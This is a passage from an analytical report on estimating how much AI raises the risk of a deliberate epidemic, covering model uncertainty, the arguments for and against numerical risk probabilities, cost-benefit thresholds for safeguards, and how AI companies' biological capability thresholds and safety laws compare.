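All three rows fit the published intervals exactly, so those intervals can't show whether AI's effect is well established. An analyst can use the model to check this by drawing the shared inputs once in each simulation run, using them for both cases and recording the ratio. Righetti does give a range for the difference, from 0.1 to 10 percentage points, with an estimate of about one. The whole range is above zero even though the intervals for the two cases overlap.

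An interval for the ratio can still be too narrow. For example, if every run doubles intent in the AI case, the interval leaves out any uncertainty about that doubling.

### When the model is wrong

A credible interval allows for uncertainty about the inputs but takes the model for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be flawed, the model may represent the problem badly, or someone may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full probability is

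P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

When the stated risk is tiny, the second term can be far larger than the first. The test case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, speaking at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster there below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of an argument. If the reasoning had a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and the risk of disaster in that case were also one in a million, the total would be 10⁻¹², and the original figure would have no noticeable effect on it.

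Fouchier's estimate that an infection in his laboratory would spread less than once in 33 billion years has the same problem. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his argument is wrong, and that if it is wrong, the risk is 0.01% a year, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for a pandemic. The chance of error alone then adds one event per million years, about 33,000 times the rate he estimated. An extremely low estimate therefore mainly reflects how much its author trusts the argument.

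Righetti's probabilities are large enough to survive better. Suppose there is a 20% chance that his model is badly wrong, and that it is then equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The corrected estimates are

Baseline: 0.8 × 0.15% + 0.1 × 0.015% + 0.1 × 1.5% = 0.27%

With AI: 0.8 × 1.0% + 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.8%

Both estimates almost double, because a tenfold underestimate raises the average much more than a tenfold overestimate lowers it, but the ratio between them doesn't change. An error about AI's effect changes only the AI case. If there is a 20% chance that AI makes no difference, the AI case falls to 0.83% while the baseline stays at 0.15%, so the increase shrinks from 0.85 percentage points to 0.68.

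The 20% is invented, but mistakes do occur in this field, as the apparent errors in Righetti's report show. Readers could find them because he published his inputs. An estimate published without its calculation may contain just as many mistakes.

### The argument for numbers

Righetti's best argument is that a company or government that declines to calculate the risk still has to make assumptions, and that a simple public model lets people dispute them one at a time. The model also shows where research would help. He considers the evidence strongest on the number of capable people and the severity of epidemics, and weakest on intent and on whether known viruses could start an epidemic. Tens of thousands of expected deaths a year would call for action, he writes, but the risk would still have to be weighed against natural pandemics and other global health problems. He compares the right response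 to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

Murray and colleagues add that regulators can enforce a limit only if it is numerical. US aviation rules, for example, require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. A numerical forecast is also easier to prove wrong than a forecast that AI will "significantly" raise risk.

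Biology also lacks the evidence that aviation has for checking its estimates. Engineers can test aircraft components thousands of times, and aircraft fly enough hours to expose a bad estimate. If a regulator set a limit of 1% a year for epidemics, Righetti's AI case would have an even chance of exceeding it, and on the fitted curve his baseline would have a 7% chance. The rule would have to state how confident the regulator must be that the limit is met, and people could argue over that as easily as over the risk.

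Another argument is that rough probabilities are unavoidable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Like people assessing AI, those engineers had no large statistical trials to cite. When people can't avoid a choice, doing nothing also carries risks, so they have to use whatever judgements they have. The paper also considers the objection that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, since anyone can claim a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny.

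### The argument against them

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe these probabilities as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They accept that assessing any risk to humanity's survival involves some speculation, because waiting for firm evidence may mean waiting too long. But governments have to set priorities among speculative risks, and they give little priority to some, such as an alien invasion. A probability should influence policy only if there is some reason to trust it, such as a record of similar events or a well-tested theory. Without either, stating a guess as a precise number makes it look like a measurement, and officials may give it more weight than they would give the same guess in words.

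They are writing about human extinction, for which there is less evidence than for an epidemic with 10,000 deaths. Data support much of Righetti's model, but the objection applies fully to intent, which accounts for almost half of the rise in his AI case when it is added last. The objection also applies to forecasts that change with the wording of the question, because they partly reflect how the survey was written.

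Unreliable numbers don't justify doing nothing either. An official who rejects an estimate of 1% as baseless can't then assume that the risk is close to zero. Governments that have no probability they trust still need some other way to decide.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues made a related criticism of the evidence itself. In their 2024 review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, they found the existing studies immature and often speculative. They identified four tests of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. One had no comparison with the internet. Two found no statistically significant benefit, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without saying how many people took part. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had been involved in three of the four. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and asked for research on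 the whole chain from information to release. (Kapoor is an author of this review too, so the two criticisms are not independent.)

Part of that review is out of date, because some controlled studies now find a clear advantage for AI over the internet. Novices solving biology problems at a computer did about 3.5 times as well with AI. In the Mythos Preview trial, people using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 11.6 for people with only the internet, according to the wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview*. Active Site's trial was the kind of realistic test with a proper control group that the reviewers had requested, and its main result supports their caution about the models of mid-2025. Their broader point also still holds, because researchers have measured separate steps, and the link from those steps to an actual attack remains a matter of judgement.

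### Between a number and no number

Aven and Renn (2009), in *The Role of Quantitative Risk Assessments for Characterizing Risk and Uncertainty*, consider problems such as terrorism, where the consequences could be large, uncertainty is high, and people may disagree about what the evidence means or which values to protect. Righetti cites them for the view that analysis of such risks should be "semi-quantitative", combining numbers with a qualitative account of what they are based on. Aven goes further in *Risk analysis and management*, listing as myths the ideas that risk equals expected value, that probabilities can express it, and that fixed limits on acceptable risk lead to high safety standards.

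For an epidemic estimate, this could mean publishing a grade for the evidence behind each input next to its value. The number of biology graduates would get a high grade and intent a low one. Readers would see that two estimates of 1% can deserve very different amounts of trust. Another version replaces exact probabilities with broad bands. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and others for a ten-level scale with bands that span orders of magnitude. Bands avoid false precision, but they can hide a real change. For example, a sevenfold rise from 0.12% to 0.84% would stay inside a band from 0.1% to 1%.

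Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' subjective judgement may be the best evidence available, but argues that analysts can ask experts for more than a probability. One simple alternative is to start from the decision and work out how large the risk would have to be to justify it. For a safeguard that removes a given share of the added risk, the break-even point is

added probability = annual cost / (share removed × deaths per epidemic × value of a life)

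Using Righetti's figures of 2.5 million deaths and $8.75 million per life, a safeguard that removes half of the risk AI adds and costs $1 billion a year is worthwhile if AI adds at least 0.009 percentage points of risk a year. That threshold is less than a tenth of the low end of Righetti's range for the increase, so the safeguard would still be worthwhile if his estimate were 100 times too high. If the safeguard costs $100 billion a year, the break-even point is 0.9 points, which is near the middle of his range, and the model can't settle whether to adopt it.

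The costs of a safeguard have to include harm to legitimate research, which is hard to value in money. The share of the risk that a safeguard would remove is also uncertain, and attackers may adapt. The Regulatory Review describes an analysis by CREATE, a US research centre on terrorism risk, of whether to fit airliners with missile defences. It found that overall safety wouldn't improve, because attackers would switch to unprotected planes, and that doing nothing, or perhaps adopting two countermeasures at once, would be more cost-effective.

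Break-even analysis partly settles the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong against a costly policy whose justification depends on whether the risk is 0.3% or 3%, but much weaker against a low-cost policy that would be justified at either level.

### What companies and governments use

AI companies mostly avoid the problem by basing decisions on what a model can do. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

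In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic said the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets the same underlying model under the name Fable, with strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial research can apply for Mythos.

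A yes-or-no finding can conceal a gradual change. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for previous models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It later judged that Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold, "with some uncertainty". If Anthropic had published its probability that each model was above the threshold, outsiders could have seen whether that probability was rising.

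The threshold can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic's policy used to describe CB-2 as helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the 2026 version, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon to meet the threshold. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but substituting for an expert sounds harder than helping one, and Mythos 5 might have met the older description.

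The public evidence for these findings has limits too. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, notes that the decision depended heavily on tests that need a lot of human labour. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic added safeguards against the development of new weapons even though it judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2. It proposes warning levels between the existing thresholds, based on which obstacles an AI model has started to remove. That would bring company rules closer to a risk model, in which each obstacle is a separate step.

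A capability finding also can't be used directly in a risk model. CB-1 and Righetti's AI case both concern people with basic technical training. But Righetti's case specifies a rise of ten percentage points in their success rate, while "meaningfully help" in CB-1 could describe a rise of two points or 20.

Other rules refer to harm as well as capability. OpenAI's safety framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Righetti concludes that his AI case meets this definition because it adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. But the definition describes the size of an outcome, while expected deaths combine size with probability. His figure is an average over many years in which nobody would die and a few in which millions might. Any epidemic in his model would count as severe harm even if its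 probability were one in a billion, so the definition alone can't show when an AI model is too risky to release.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds the same difference in companies' rules for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both AI safety laws, define catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so an attack could meet their definition with a two-hundredth of the deaths that Righetti's model requires.

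National risk registers come closest to using the kind of estimate described in this report. The UK's register places each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact. Righetti shows an attack by a lone individual moving to a more worrying part of that grid in his AI case. If a register's likelihood bands had boundaries at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25% a year, officials would place his baseline in the lowest band using the median and in the second lowest using the mean. His interval for the AI case would cover four of the five bands.

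| Rule or tool | What it depends on | Does it need a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | What a model can do | No, although setting the levels requires a view of the risk |
| OpenAI's "High" cyber level | What a model can do | No |
| OpenAI's definition of severe harm | Size of the outcome | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE definitions | Size of the outcome and AI's contribution to it | No number |
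| Google DeepMind's cyber threshold | Added expected harm | Yes |
| National risk register | Likelihood and impact | Yes, but a band is enough |
| Cost–benefit test of a safeguard | Harm avoided and cost | Yes, but a lower limit may be enough |

### Checking a published estimate

The questions below apply to any published estimate. The answers are for Righetti's headline figure that AI could add about $100 billion a year in expected harm.

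| Question | Answer for the $100 billion figure |
|---|---|
| What is the event, and over what period? | A deliberate epidemic with over 10,000 deaths, started by at most five people, in a single year |
| What does the increase assume about AI? | That it passes two demanding tests. The models of mid-2025 almost certainly fell short of the laboratory one |
| Does it allow for safeguards? | No new ones |
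| Is it a median or a mean? | A difference between medians. Fitted means give over $430 billion |
| How wide is the range? | $10 billion to $1 trillion, if the model is right |
| Which weak input matters most? | Intent. The lower rate in Righetti's own appendix would cut the increase to about a seventh |
| Has anyone checked it independently? | Eleven reviewers gave similar medians, but only after reading his |
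| Which decisions would survive a large error? | Safeguards that cost a few billion dollars a year and remove much of the added risk |

Using the mean instead of the median multiplies the $100 billion by about four, and using the lower rate of intent divides it by about seven. Both changes together give roughly $60 billion. At that figure, a safeguard that removed half of the added risk would still easily be justified if it cost $1 billion a year, but not if it cost $100 billion. The $100 billion cost would be justified using the mean with Righetti's original rate of intent.
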